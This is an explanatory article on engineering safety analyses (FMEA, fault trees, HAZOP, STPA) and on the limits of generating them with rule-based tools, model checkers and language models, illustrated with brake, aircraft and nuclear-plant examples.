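# Automatically generated safety analyses and the risk of trusting them too much

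## What a safety analysis contains and how software can produce one

A safety analysis is a systematic study of how a system could cause harm. Engineers in aviation, car manufacturing, process plants and nuclear power write one while they are designing a system, and an independent reviewer usually checks it before an authority approves the system for use. The work is slow and repetitive. A team goes through the functions or parts one at a time and records how each can go wrong and what the consequences would be. Even a car brake takes hundreds of entries.

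Software can now produce much of a safety analysis. Some programs apply fixed rules to an engineering model of the system. More recently, engineers have begun asking language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write the analysis from a plain-language description. A generated analysis, meaning one whose content came from either kind of software, can look as thorough as one that a team debated for weeks. Whether it deserves the same trust is harder to tell, partly because of what these documents contain.

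### The analysis of a brake

In an example passenger car, pressing the brake pedal sends pressure to the wheels through two separate hydraulic channels, A and B. Each channel serves one front wheel and the rear wheel diagonally opposite. An electronic antilock controller can lower the pressure in either channel when a wheel is about to lock. Most light vehicles have a split brake of this general sort, according to Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA. The split allows one channel to keep working when the other leaks. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the United Nations braking rules for passenger cars, the parts of the brake unaffected by a failure must be able to stop the car. The drafters assumed that the main brake would have no more than one failure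 at a time.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For this car, one hazard is that the car does not slow when the driver brakes. A failure mode is a way a component can fail, such as channel A losing pressure. People often confuse the two. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas, gives "brake failure" as a typical mistake in a list of hazards, because it names a cause inside one component rather than a state of the whole vehicle. An analyst who starts from the broken brake easily overlooks the ways a car with working brakes can fail to stop.

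The most familiar format is the FMEA, or failure mode and effects analysis, a table that follows each failure mode to its effects. One row for the brake might read:

| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the car | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A: carry pressure to the left front and right rear wheels | No pressure | Leaking brake line | Car needs a longer distance to stop; channel B still brakes two wheels | Red warning lamp when the pressures in the two channels differ |

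A full FMEA also has scores for the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance that a safeguard detects it. Becker and colleagues left out the likelihoods and safeguards because they were studying a generic brake and had no data from an actual design.

An FMEA row covers one failure at a time, so it gives little information about what happens when both channels are empty. Engineers analyze combinations of failures with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the branches below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur.

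```
Car does not slow when the driver brakes
└── OR
    ├── Controller wrongly releases pressure in both channels
    └── AND
        ├── Channel A loses pressure
        └── Channel B loses pressure
```

An analyst uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the unwanted event. The two in this tree are the controller fault alone and the loss of both A and B. A cut set with a single member deserves attention first, because nothing else has to fail for the event to occur.

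The arithmetic is simple when the failures are rare. The probability of the top event is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the cut sets:

P(no braking) ≈ P(controller fault) + P(A lost) × P(B lost)

Suppose that, over some period without repairs, each channel has a one in a thousand chance of losing pressure and the controller fault has a chance of one in ten million. Multiplying the chances for the two channels and adding the controller fault gives a total of about 1.1 in a million. But the multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose there is also a one in a hundred thousand chance that a mechanic fills both channels from the same bad batch of fluid. That chance alone is about ten times the total calculated from the tree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several parts assumed to fail independently. In *Fault Tree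 Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, the NASA manual on the method, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) treat any cut set made up of identical parts as a warning sign for this reason.

They also point out that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judged realistic, not everything that can go wrong. The brake tree above, for example, omits the pedal. UNECE allows engineers to treat a pedal as not liable to break if, among other conditions, it is amply sized and easy to reach for maintenance, and an analyst who relies on that permission will leave it out. That is probably reasonable, but a reader who sees only the finished tree cannot tell whether the analyst considered the pedal and dismissed it or never thought of it.

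A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, is a team review of how a system could deviate from what its designers intended. In a chemical plant, the team works through prompts such as "no flow" or "more pressure". Becker and colleagues adapted the method to a car, using seven prompts, including "less than intended", "incorrect direction" and "locked function". For example, applying "locked function" to the function "release the brakes when the driver lifts the foot" gives a malfunction in which brake channel A keeps its pressure after the driver has let go, so the car slows unintentionally and may pull to one side. From 23 brake functions, they identified 171 malfunctions, of which 159 could lead to a hazard. They note in a footnote that the list is not exhaustive and depends on how the system is defined, how the analyst interprets the prompts and what the analyst considers worth noting.

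STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from commands and feedback instead of broken parts. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or electronic, and asks of every command how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways: a controller does not give a command that the situation requires, gives one that causes a hazard, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the resulting hazard:

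*The antilock controller gives the command to release pressure in both channels while the driver is braking and no wheel is about to lock. [Hazard: the car does not slow when the driver brakes]*

The analyst then looks for reasons why this could happen. One is a faulty controller. Another is a working controller that receives a misleading wheel-speed signal, and the method is designed to find reasons of this second kind. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and quickly applied high engine power, which accelerated the aircraft into an embankment. No component had failed, so even a flawless FMEA of the reversers could have no row for this sequence of events.

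None of the methods has replaced the others. The German car industry association VDA (2025) lists FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA side by side in a recent volume on methods. Engineers combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim in the safety case for the brake might be that after the loss of either channel, the driver can still stop the car within the distance that the regulation allows. To support it, the engineers would explain why the loss of one channel leaves the other intact, and attach the fault tree and the results of track tests with each channel disabled in turn. If the fault tree omits the bad batch of fluid, this claim can still be true for a leaking line, but a higher-level claim that the driver never loses both channels would be wrong.

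### Who writes it, who checks it and what depends on it

The manufacturer's own engineers write the analysis. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on emergency braking systems, requires the manufacturer to establish and maintain the fault analysis, using FMEA, fault tree analysis or a similar method, and to open it to inspection when the vehicle is submitted for approval.

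ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, describes the checks that come next under ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electronics in cars. Verification reviews cover individual documents, such as the software safety requirements. Confirmation reviews cover the safety plan, the safety analyses, the safety concept and the safety case. Auditors check whether the company follows its documented processes. For the more serious risks, the overall safety achieved is then judged by an assessor, who must be more independent the higher the risk. ISO 26262 grades risk by how severe the harm would be, how often drivers meet the situation and how well they could control it. The hazards of the brake that Becker and colleagues studied ranged from the lowest grade to the highest.

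A Technical Service, an outside test organisation that works for the approval authority, examines a representative car. The authority then grants or refuses approval for the vehicle type, which includes every car built to that design.

Safety requirements and tests can depend on the analysis well before that point, however. Becker and colleagues derived 198 safety requirements from their analysis, then used the same results to propose tests. This is sensible practice, but a hazard that the analysis omits produces no requirement and quite possibly no test. The reviewer and the assessor can judge the entries in front of them, but to notice a missing one they have to think of it themselves.

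### Two kinds of generator

Much of the case for automation is that manual analyses become outdated. In *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis*, Kabir describes fault tree analysis as mainly manual work, often based on informal models that quickly fall out of date as the design changes. If someone adds a valve to channel B of a brake in March, a fault tree from January no longer matches the brake's design.

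The older remedy is a rule-based generator. Engineers build a formal model of the system and annotate each component with its possible failures. For channel A, they might record that no pressure comes out if the line leaks or if no pressure goes in. The program follows the connections in the model and joins these local statements into a fault tree or an FMEA. Kabir reviews several tools and modelling languages of this type, including HiP-HOPS and AltaRica. The same model always gives the same output, and after the valve arrives in March, the engineers update the model and run the program again. The engineers still have to supply the failures. If nobody has annotated the channels with contaminated fluid, or modelled the service procedure that fills both, the program will leave that failure out on every run.

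The second kind of generator is a language model. It takes ordinary text or diagrams and writes hazards, table rows or unsafe commands, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, collects studies in which language models produced fault trees, FMEAs, HAZOP reports and STPA entries, and calls the technology "genuinely useful yet inconsistent". Some of the inconsistency arises because people usually run these models with software that picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same description of the brake can list different hazards.

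A language model can also add content that is not in the description, which is sometimes the main reason to use one. Given two paragraphs about the brake, it may mention that the fluid can boil on a long mountain descent, a hazard that the engineer forgot to include and that a rule-based tool could not have supplied. But it may also list a backup pressure sensor in channel B as a safeguard when the car has no such sensor. Both additions appear in the same fluent style and table format, so only someone who knows the car can tell which is correct.

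Repeatability makes a generator easier to test but not necessarily safer, because an omission in the model recurs identically in every run. Human authors also disagree with one another. Siddique holds that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system and regards this as a normal feature of safety judgement, but offers it as a premise and does not measure it.

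Two questions matter more for anyone who has to rely on a generated analysis, and the first is which errors pass into it unnoticed. Becker and colleagues assumed that the tyres work, and stated that tyre faults would need an analysis of their own. A program that started from their description of the brake would inherit the assumption but might leave out the statement about tyre faults. That omission could matter, because GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026), an entry in a tracker of vehicle regulation, records a collision in which a tyre failed and set off the antilock function when it was unsafe. The United Kingdom responded by proposing that a manufacturer's fault analysis must also cover faults in the other systems on which a braking function depends. A UN working party adopted an amended version in September 2026, and a final vote is due in March 2027.

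The second question is whether people check generated work less well than they check their own or a colleague's. Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, and a finished draft seems likely to encourage it. Siddique worries that engineers who start from such a draft will keep to its framing. The paper also suggests that managers who have watched software draft a preliminary analysis in minutes may stop giving engineers time to think about unusual cases.

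## How fault trees and failure tables are generated from an engineering model

A rule-based generator needs only a small model of the example brake. The engineer draws a pedal, two hydraulic channels and the car's wheels, then connects the pedal to both channels and each channel to its two wheels. Each component also gets a list of the ways it can fail and a rule for how it passes on a failure from elsewhere.

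| Component | Own failure and its probability per trip | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal | None entered | None |
| Channel A | Leak A, 0.001 | No pressure comes out if A leaks or no pressure comes in |
| Channel B | Leak B, 0.001 | No pressure comes out if B leaks or no pressure comes in |
| Wheels | None entered | The car does not slow if no pressure arrives from A and none from B |

The engineer has entered no failures for the pedal, relying on the permission in the UN braking rules.

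### From the model to a probability

The engineer picks an unwanted output, here "the car does not slow", and the program works backwards from it. The rule for the wheels has two conditions that must both hold, so the program puts an AND gate under the top event. It follows the connection to channel A, where either a leak or missing pressure at the input is enough, and adds an OR gate. The input leads to the pedal, which has no failures in the model, so the program deletes that branch. The program handles channel B the same way. The finished tree has one minimal cut set, leak A together with leak B, with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, per trip.

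This first model has no antilock controller. Suppose the engineer adds one, connects it to both channels and gives it a single failure, wrongly releasing the pressure in both, with a probability of 0.0000001 per trip. "No pressure from A" can now result from leak A or from the controller fault, and the same holds for B. Writing A and B for the leaks and C for the controller fault, the program multiplies out the AND gate:

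(A or C) and (B or C) = (A and B) or (A and C) or (C and B) or C

The last term, "C and C", is the same as C. The two terms that pair the controller fault with a leak are redundant, since the fault is enough on its own. Deleting them leaves C alone and A with B, which are the two cut sets of the hand-drawn tree. The total rises to 0.0000011.

The program has to do the reduction before the arithmetic. If it first calculated the chance of losing each channel and then multiplied the two results, it would get about 0.0000010002. The controller fault would add almost nothing to this total, because the program would have treated one controller as two independent ones.

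Combinations of failures are harder to track in a large tree. Kabir describes a classic procedure, MOCUS, that lists them in a table. Each AND gate adds columns, each OR gate adds rows, and the program then removes redundant rows. The table can become very large, so many tools use faster procedures. Citing the NASA handbook, Kabir adds that summing the probabilities of the cut sets is usually accurate enough if every individual failure has a probability below 0.1.

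### Composing local failure rules

HiP-HOPS, short for Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies, follows essentially the same procedure as the brake example above. Engineers draw a model in ordinary engineering software such as Matlab Simulink and annotate it with rules, which can cover an output that is missing, present when it should not be, wrong, too early or too late. They can save an annotated component in a library and reuse it in later designs.

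Kabir's worked example is a steam boiler with three pressure sensors, a controller and two relief valves. The controller opens the valves when at least two sensors report high pressure. Each sensor and each valve can have an electrical or a mechanical defect, and the controller can have a hardware fault, so the engineer enters eleven failures. If the unwanted event is that neither valve opens, these failures give 17 minimal cut sets: the controller fault alone, four pairs of valve defects and twelve pairs of sensor defects. An engineer could find all 17 by hand, but real systems have far more than six parts, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

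HiP-HOPS also turns the cut sets into an FMEA that lists the system-level effects of each failure, both alone and in combination with others. For the brake, this FMEA would therefore include leak A's contribution to a total loss of braking, which a conventional FMEA would not contain.

AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, is a standard language for describing the hardware and software of computer-controlled systems. Its error annex extension lets engineers add failure information to the same description. In *Automatic Generation of Static Fault Trees from AADL Models*, Joshi, Vestal and Binns generated fault trees from such a description of a system in which two copies of a program run on two processors linked by a data bus. Their rules separate a component that has gone silent from one that sends corrupt data. A copy of the program ignores a bad input as long as its other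 input is good. The model also records which processor runs each copy, so the tool can trace a failure from a processor to its software even though no data connection joins them.

In both methods, the engineer must supply the failures and the rules for how they spread. Joshi and colleagues also warn that the error annex cannot express some kinds of failure, and these will be missing from the generated tree unless somebody considers them separately.

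Loops and timing are technical weaknesses. In the two-processor example, the bus can corrupt a processor and a processor can corrupt the bus, so a backward trace would never end. The prototype stops when it reaches a component it has already visited on the same path. Joshi and colleagues call this solution rather simplistic and say it needs rigorous evaluation. Their tree can also include gates that require one failure to come before another, but the commercial program they used to calculate the probabilities treats these as ordinary AND gates.

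### AltaRica

In AltaRica, a language designed for this kind of modelling, the engineer describes each component by its possible states and the events that move it from one to another. Channel A would have the states "intact" and "leaking", and the event "leak" would change it from intact to leaking. An equation sets the outgoing pressure equal to the incoming pressure while the channel is intact, and to zero while it is leaking. The model therefore includes both normal and failed behaviour, and the engineer can run it, trigger a leak on the screen and watch the effect on the wheels. Backup equipment that starts only after the main equipment has failed is also easier to describe this way than in an ordinary fault tree.

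Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA tested the AltaRica language on an aircraft's hydraulic and electrical systems, using Cecilia OCAS, a tool developed by the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. Bieber, Bougnol and colleagues report in *Safety Assessment with AltaRica* that building a system model was quick once they had a library of components. The hydraulic model needed about 15 types of component and the electrical model about 20, and the team could join the two models to check requirements that involved both systems.

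The leaking pipe was harder to model than the brake example would suggest. A leak first lowers the pressure downstream and only later empties the circuit, so the model had to represent both fluid and pressure. Information about the leak also had to reach components upstream, so the model needed flows in both directions. This created apparent loops, which AltaRica rejected even though valves in the real system prevented failures from circulating. The team broke the loops with small time delays, but the delays made the result depend on the order of events. The fault tree generator in OCAS works only when the order doesn't affect the result, so the team could no longer generate fault trees from their models and had to search for sequences of events instead.

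Morel and Chauvet (2007), in *Evaluation Altarica / OCAS autour d'une architecture avionique d'un Regional Jet*, met the same restriction at Thales Avionics. They modelled a regional jet's cockpit displays and the three chains of sensors that supply them with air data, a system for which Thales already had conventional fault trees. They liked the reusable models and the quick early results, but complained that the number of combinations exploded and that limiting it could take a very experienced modeller. They also complained that the tool produced a fault tree only from a static model, which they thought removed much of the reason for using the language. The tool could always list sequences of failures, but Thales's customers expected a fault tree as well.

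AltaRica has changed since those trials. According to Kabir, the first version took too much computing power for industrial systems, the second was faster but handled loops and two-way flows badly, and the third, AltaRica 3.0, can represent both. Its generated fault trees still do not capture the order of events. IRT Saint Exupéry's *MBSA Modelling guide and validation report* (2023), written to give aircraft engineers a shared AltaRica method, still lists control loops among the main difficulties for people building models.

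Some tools combine AltaRica with local failure rules. In *Model-based System Engineering for Fault Tree Generation and Analysis*, Yakymets, Jaber and Lanusse start from a drawing annotated much as in HiP-HOPS, convert it to AltaRica, and pass the result to one program that finds the cut sets and another that calculates the probability. They tried this on a railway signal whose green light should be on when no train is present. A failure in any one of five components was enough to turn the light off, with a total probability of 0.00263. The conversion defines a component's correct behaviour as the absence of its listed failures, so the AltaRica version contains no more information about the component than the engineer's annotations did.

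### Letting a model checker search for failures

A model checker is a program that examines every state a modelled system can reach and reports any that violates a stated requirement. Engineers use it mainly to find design errors in systems whose parts all work. In *The FSAP/NuSMV-SA Safety Analysis Platform*, Bozzano and Villafiorita adapted a model checker to safety analysis by first adding faults to the model.

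The designer supplies a model of normal behaviour. The safety engineer then chooses which components can fail and how, using a library of failures that includes an output stuck at one value, a random output, a brief glitch and an inverted signal. The software adds these to the model as events that may or may not occur. The engineer also states a requirement in a formal notation, usually by filling in a template, and the model checker returns all the minimal combinations of failures that can violate the requirement.

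With a model checker, nobody has to write down how each failure spreads, as they do with local rules. For example, a brake model might include the controller's normal logic, which releases the pressure in a wheel's channel if that wheel's speed sensor reads zero while the car is moving. The engineer adds one fault from the library, a sensor stuck at zero. A stuck sensor on a channel A wheel combined with a leak in channel B leaves the car without brakes, and the model checker would report this pair even if the engineer had never connected the two faults. With local rules, the pair would appear only if somebody had written that a faulty speed signal can cause a loss of pressure.

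Bieber and colleagues translated their AltaRica models into the input of a model checker. In an early version of the electrical model, the checker found several sequences that broke a requirement, each combining one or two failures with six or seven time delays. The engineers had explored the same model by hand in the simulator without finding them. The sequences helped them trace a mistake in how they had defined the control of the electrical switches.

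The number of states to search grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem called state explosion. Thirty components with two states each have about a billion combined states, and each additional component doubles the number. Modern model checkers reduce the problem by handling large sets of states as single formulas. Bieber and colleagues checked all their requirements in less than ten seconds, although some depended on as many as 100 yes-or-no variables. Larger models can still have too many states to check, and Kabir also lists state explosion as a limitation of AltaRica and AADL.

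Kabir also finds the fault trees from FSAP/NuSMV-SA hard to follow for complex systems. They are flat, with one OR gate at the top and an AND gate below it for each combination of failures. A reviewer can see that a stuck sensor and a leak together disable the brake, but not that the sensor acts through the controller. The platform did not calculate probabilities either.

The same research group in Trento presented a newer platform in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015). A related paper by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, removes the step of choosing faults. The designer gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. At every level of the design, the software treats a breach of a component's contract as that component's failure, and it produces a layered tree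 that follows the structure of the system. The paper's example is an aircraft wheel brake with normal, alternate and emergency systems, in which two redundant control units command the normal system. This method requires the least work from the safety engineer, but it makes the analysis depend more on the contracts. The tree does not show the physical ways in which a control unit can fail, and it cannot include the violation of a property that no designer wrote into a contract.

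### The case for generating the analysis

The strongest argument for generating safety analyses from the engineering model is probably that they stay consistent with the design, as in the example of the valve added to channel B. Bozzano and colleagues describe design and safety assessment as the work of separate teams, who may be using versions of the components that no longer match.

Kaukewitsch, Papist and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions*, show how changing a controller's logic changes the generated fault tree. Their system at Siemens has three fire detectors and a controller. In one version, the controller raises the alarm unless all three detectors report no fire, so the tree for a missed fire requires all three to fail. In the other, the controller follows the majority, so any two failures are enough. If each detector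 missed one fire in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance of a missed alarm would rise from one in a million to about three in ten thousand. However, the majority version requires two faulty detectors to cause a false alarm, instead of one. Engineers can compare the designs for both missed fires and false alarms by changing the controller's logic and generating the trees again, although the method so far handles only simple logic.

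Being able to repeat the analysis with little effort matters most early in a project, when the design is still easy to change. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on MISSA, a European research project on aircraft safety assessment, lists the rising cost of demonstrating safety and the limit on design iterations among the industry's reasons for wanting new methods.

Generation also prevents inconsistent naming, which is easy to introduce and hard to spot. Suppose an analyst drawing the brake tree by hand labels the same failure "controller fault" under channel A but "antilock unit releases pressure" under channel B. The software that calculates the probability will treat these as separate events, and the controller fault will again add almost nothing to the total. A generator takes the name from the model, so the same failure has the same name wherever it occurs. Joshi and colleagues list this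 among the benefits of their tool, along with trees that make shared causes visible.

However, their evidence for these benefits is a prototype and a very small example, and they did not count the mistakes in hand-made and generated trees. The argument that generation reduces copying errors is convincing because of how the software works, but these studies do not show how many it prevents in practice.

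### Use in industry and acceptance by authorities

Adoption has been slower than the research might suggest. As late as 2020, Kaukewitsch and colleagues wrote that experts in industry still produced fault trees and FMEAs mainly by hand. Much of the documented use outside universities consists of trials like those at Airbus and Thales. The Italian aircraft maker Alenia Aeronautica helped evaluate FSAP/NuSMV-SA. Morel and Chauvet ended their trial by asking whether an authority would accept the more dynamic kind of AltaRica model for certification, and noted that a company would have to invest heavily in licences, training and administration.

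Official guidance for civil aircraft now covers this approach to some extent. In December 2023, SAE International published *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) as ARP4761A, replacing a 1996 edition. *EVTOL Flight Control System Safety*, a paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, describes model-based safety analysis as new in this edition. Manufacturers may use the guideline to show compliance with American and European certification rules, according to SAE International, but it does not require them to generate safety analyses from a model. They also do not strictly need the guideline to use such analyses, because the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's advice on the main safety rule for aircraft systems, offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance.

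Dassault had taken that freedom many years earlier with the Falcon 7X, a business jet with electronic flight controls. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, gives the details in *Serious incident on 24 May 2011 during descent to Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2016). Dassault based the safety assessment of the flight controls on OCAS and chose the method in consultation with EASA, the European aviation safety agency. The tool went through qualification, which means gathering the evidence a standard requires before anyone may rely on a tool's output. Dassault submitted a summary of the dangerous conditions, the minimal cut sets with their probabilities and a list of every failure it had considered. EASA approved the assessment and certified the aircraft in April 2007.

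One of the conditions was control surface runaway, in which a surface moves without a command and none of the aircraft's systems stops it. The rules required a probability of no more than one in a billion per flying hour, and the assessment gave 0.22 in a billion. BEA says this type of method gives designers and safety engineers the same view of the system, which reduces misunderstandings. It adds that the results depend on how well the model represents the system, that such models rarely cover brief or time-dependent faults, and that the output can be too large to use in full.

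In May 2011, the horizontal stabiliser of a Falcon 7X ran to its full nose-up position during a descent. The fleet had flown about 75,000 hours by then. The crew regained control after more than two and a half minutes. The fault was in the stabiliser's electronic control unit, but Dassault's cut sets and list of failures included no failure of that unit.

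## Errors that stay hidden in a generated analysis

A generator can combine the failures in its model perfectly and still miss a failure like that of the Falcon's control unit. Most of the obvious checks on its output would not reveal the omission.

### Wrong derivations and wrong premises

A generated analysis can contain a wrong derivation, where the program derives a false conclusion from a correct model of the system, or a wrong premise, where the program works correctly but the model is inaccurate. A reviewer can find a wrong derivation by comparing the output with the model or by repeating the calculation. Neither check reveals a wrong premise, which is an unseen error, meaning an error that no check can detect if it assumes the system description is correct.

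Wrong derivations do occur. NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007) records Steve Epstein, a consultant on nuclear risk software, telling advisers to the US nuclear regulator about one. A group of developers had asked Epstein and two colleagues to examine a new method that was supposed to set upper and lower limits on the true probability. Epstein took one of the group's own examples, calculated the exact value another way and found that it lay outside the limits. Finding the mistake required no knowledge of power plants, because the example contained everything needed to work out the right answer. Epstein also admitted that nobody had ever reviewed the algorithms in RISKMAN, Epstein's own program.

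A wrong premise is harder to find. Suppose that electric pumps build up the pressure in the two brake channels, and that both pumps run on one power supply, which fails on one trip in ten thousand. The engineer who drew the model treated each pump as part of its channel and forgot the supply. Leaving aside the antilock controller to keep the numbers simple, the program calculates:

P(no braking) = P(A lost) × P(B lost) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

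The true figure also includes the supply:

P(no braking) ≈ P(supply fails) + P(A lost) × P(B lost) = 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101

The driver is roughly 100 times as likely to lose the brakes as the analysis indicates. Yet a reviewer who compares the tree with the model will find that every branch matches. Running the program again, or running a different one, gives the same figure. A mathematical proof that the algorithm is correct would not reveal the error either. The tree also looks complete, with two channels, a leak in each and an AND gate above them. The reviewer has to consult something other than the model, such as the car's wiring diagram, to notice the omission.

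### How errors get into the analysis

Careful examination of the model or the calculation can reveal some of the errors below, so these are not unseen errors in the strict sense. They stay hidden when nobody does that examination.

| Error | Example in the brake | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part or dependency | Both pumps run on one power supply, which is not in the model | Trace the power, fluid and signals of each channel back to their source in the actual car |
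| Missing or wrong failure | Channel A can lose pressure in the model, but cannot keep its pressure after the driver lifts the foot | Compare the list of failures with repair records and with a HAZOP by people who have not seen the model |
| Failure lost at an interface | Channel A passes on "low pressure", but the rule for the wheels mentions only "no pressure" | Search the model for failures that lead nowhere |
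| Behaviour that the notation cannot express | Each channel stores enough pressure for three stops after the supply fails, but the tree has only "works" and "does not work" | Simulate the failure over time, or disconnect the supply on a test track |
| Discarded combinations | The program drops thousands of improbable cut sets that together matter | Calculate the exact value, or keep more cut sets and see whether the total rises |
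| Outdated model | The factory has switched to a different pump | Compare the model with current drawings and with a newly built car |

*Opportunities and Challenges in Integrating System Safety Models into SysML* (Sherry, Shortle and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a missing dependency in an aircraft safety analysis. A primary flight controller has a backup, and the fault tree multiplies their probabilities of failure. According to a note beside the formula, this assumes no common cause and no shared hardware. In a later version of the example, both controllers use the same sensor. With the large probabilities chosen for illustration, the chance of losing control is about 0.60, compared with 0.55 if the sensors were separate. The relative gap is much wider for reliable parts. If each sensor and controller failed once in a thousand flights, the chance of losing both controllers would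 be about four in a million with separate sensors, but just over one in a thousand with a shared one.

Engineers leave some dependencies out of the model on purpose. In *Binding Fault Logic to System Design*, Clegg, Stamp and McDermid describe how Rolls-Royce added failure information to the design model of an engine control system. The model covers how a failure of one function affects others, but not fuel leaks, lightning strikes, common causes or the results of zonal analysis, in which engineers look at what equipment sits close together. Two channels can be entirely separate in a model of functions even though their cables share a duct, where one fire could destroy both.

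A model can also include a failure but give it the wrong probability. Sherry and colleagues give the example of a flight control unit that fails once in 1,000 hours of testing. An engineer would naturally enter a rate of one in a thousand per hour. But even if that rate is right, 63 percent of such tests would produce some other number of failures, and more than a third would produce none. A single rate in the model doesn't show how many failures it is based on. Sherry and colleagues propose entering a range of plausible rates for each part and having the software calculate a range for the top event.

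Interfaces can hide failures because a rule may deliberately block them. In the two-processor system of Joshi and colleagues, the rule for ignoring a single bad input assumes that the software can identify it. If it cannot, one corrupt input is enough to cause a wrong result, but the generated tree shows a wrong result only when two inputs are corrupt. Clegg and colleagues suggest scripts that check whether every failure in the model enters a gate or a connection and whether every functional failure leads to a hazard. Such a script would find the "low pressure" failure that leads nowhere in the brake model, but would not detect a rule that blocks a failure for a mistaken reason.

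Limits of the notation can make the result too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. When a program treats "A fails before B" as an ordinary AND, it also counts the cases in which B fails first, so the calculated probability is too high. The effect of loops is harder to judge. The tool that Joshi and colleagues built cuts a loop at the first repeated component, so the cut falls in different places on different branches. The tree can then contain two different explanations of the same failure in the same processor, and a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the difference is real or comes from the cutting.

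### Cut sets that the program discards

A large model can have more cut sets than a computer can list. Programs therefore drop those below a chosen probability, a step called truncation, and add up the probabilities of the rest. Epstein and Rauzy show how this can go wrong in *Can We Trust PSA?* (2010, first published in 2005). Suppose a program keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each and drops a million that are each a hundred times less likely. The ones it keeps add up to one in a million, but the ones it drops add up to ten in a million, so the result leaves out most of the risk.

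Adding the probabilities of the cut sets is accurate enough for rare failures, but it causes the opposite error, an overestimate, because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. If a system has six parts, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, and fails when any three of them fail, the sum is 0.02 and the exact probability is 0.01585.

Epstein and Rauzy tested the shortcuts on a model of a Japanese nuclear plant that loses its outside electricity supply. The model used an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works, and had 181 paths, called sequences. They compared the usual method with a binary decision diagram, which needs a lot of memory but stores all the combinations in a logical formula compactly enough to calculate an exact probability. Epstein told the NRC advisers that the usual method gave too low a figure for 53 sequences and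 too high a figure for the other 128. Nine figures were at least 50 percent too low. The ranking of the sequences also changed.

It isn't clear how much these errors matter in practice. One adviser asked whether the largest errors were in sequences too rare to matter, and Epstein could not remember. In another comparison, many individual sequences were wrong, but the total probability of damage to the reactor core was almost exactly right. Epstein called this fortuitous, because nothing in the mathematics makes the errors cancel. They did not cancel for the service water system of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where the usual method gave a result too low by a factor of about ten.

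Truncation also distorts rankings of components. If every cut set that contains a valve falls below the limit, the program will report that losing the valve makes no difference, and the plant's managers may inspect it less often. Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation* that a limit chosen to give an accurate total needs to be checked again before anyone uses it to rank components.

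A detailed model can give a false impression of how much of it affects the result. In a model of an American plant that Epstein described, the fault tree for the largest accident sequence was 133 levels deep. Only the top four levels affected the 462 cut sets that remained after truncation, and about 95 percent of the gates played no part in the calculation. These are all errors in deriving the result from the model, and an exact calculation can reveal them. But Epstein and Rauzy say that most practitioners largely ignore truncation, and until shortly before their study nobody could calculate the exact value for a model of that size. Automatic generation probably makes the problem more common, since engineers can enlarge a model with little work.

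### When designers and safety engineers share a model

Sherry and colleagues point out that safety engineers who keep their own model can misread the design or fail to keep up with its changes. According to Clegg and colleagues, reworking the analysis after design changes is also its largest single cost. Their solution is a shared model, in which the safety engineer takes a component and its connections from the design model and adds the failures. If the designers later change a connection, the failure logic changes too.

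Some engineers used to defend the separate model as an independent check on the design. Clegg and colleagues report that opinion has shifted towards a single source to improve quality and productivity, though they concede there is little evidence of either benefit so far. They are convinced their own method will bring large improvements, but cannot offer hard evidence.

When a safety team reuses the designers' model, a second chance to notice omissions is lost. Suppose the designers leave one shared part in ten out of their model, and a safety team working from the wiring diagrams would also overlook one in ten, independently of the designers. Together they would miss one in a hundred. If the safety team starts from the designers' model instead, it will probably miss the same one in ten. The model is then a common cause of error, much as the power supply is a common cause of failure. A separate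 model helps less than this in practice, because the two teams read many of the same documents and talk to each other, but its benefit is unlikely to be zero.

Design models also leave out information that matters for safety, even when they contain no mistakes. Rolls-Royce first tried to link its existing fault trees to the design of the adjustable vanes that control airflow into an engine's compressor. The design described how the vane control worked on either of two channels, but covered switching between them elsewhere. The fault trees were largely about losing both channels, so much of their logic had no counterpart in the description of the vanes. In one case, the controller commanded too high a vane position because a different function had reported too low a position. An engineer who followed the design hierarchy downwards would not have reached the source of the fault.

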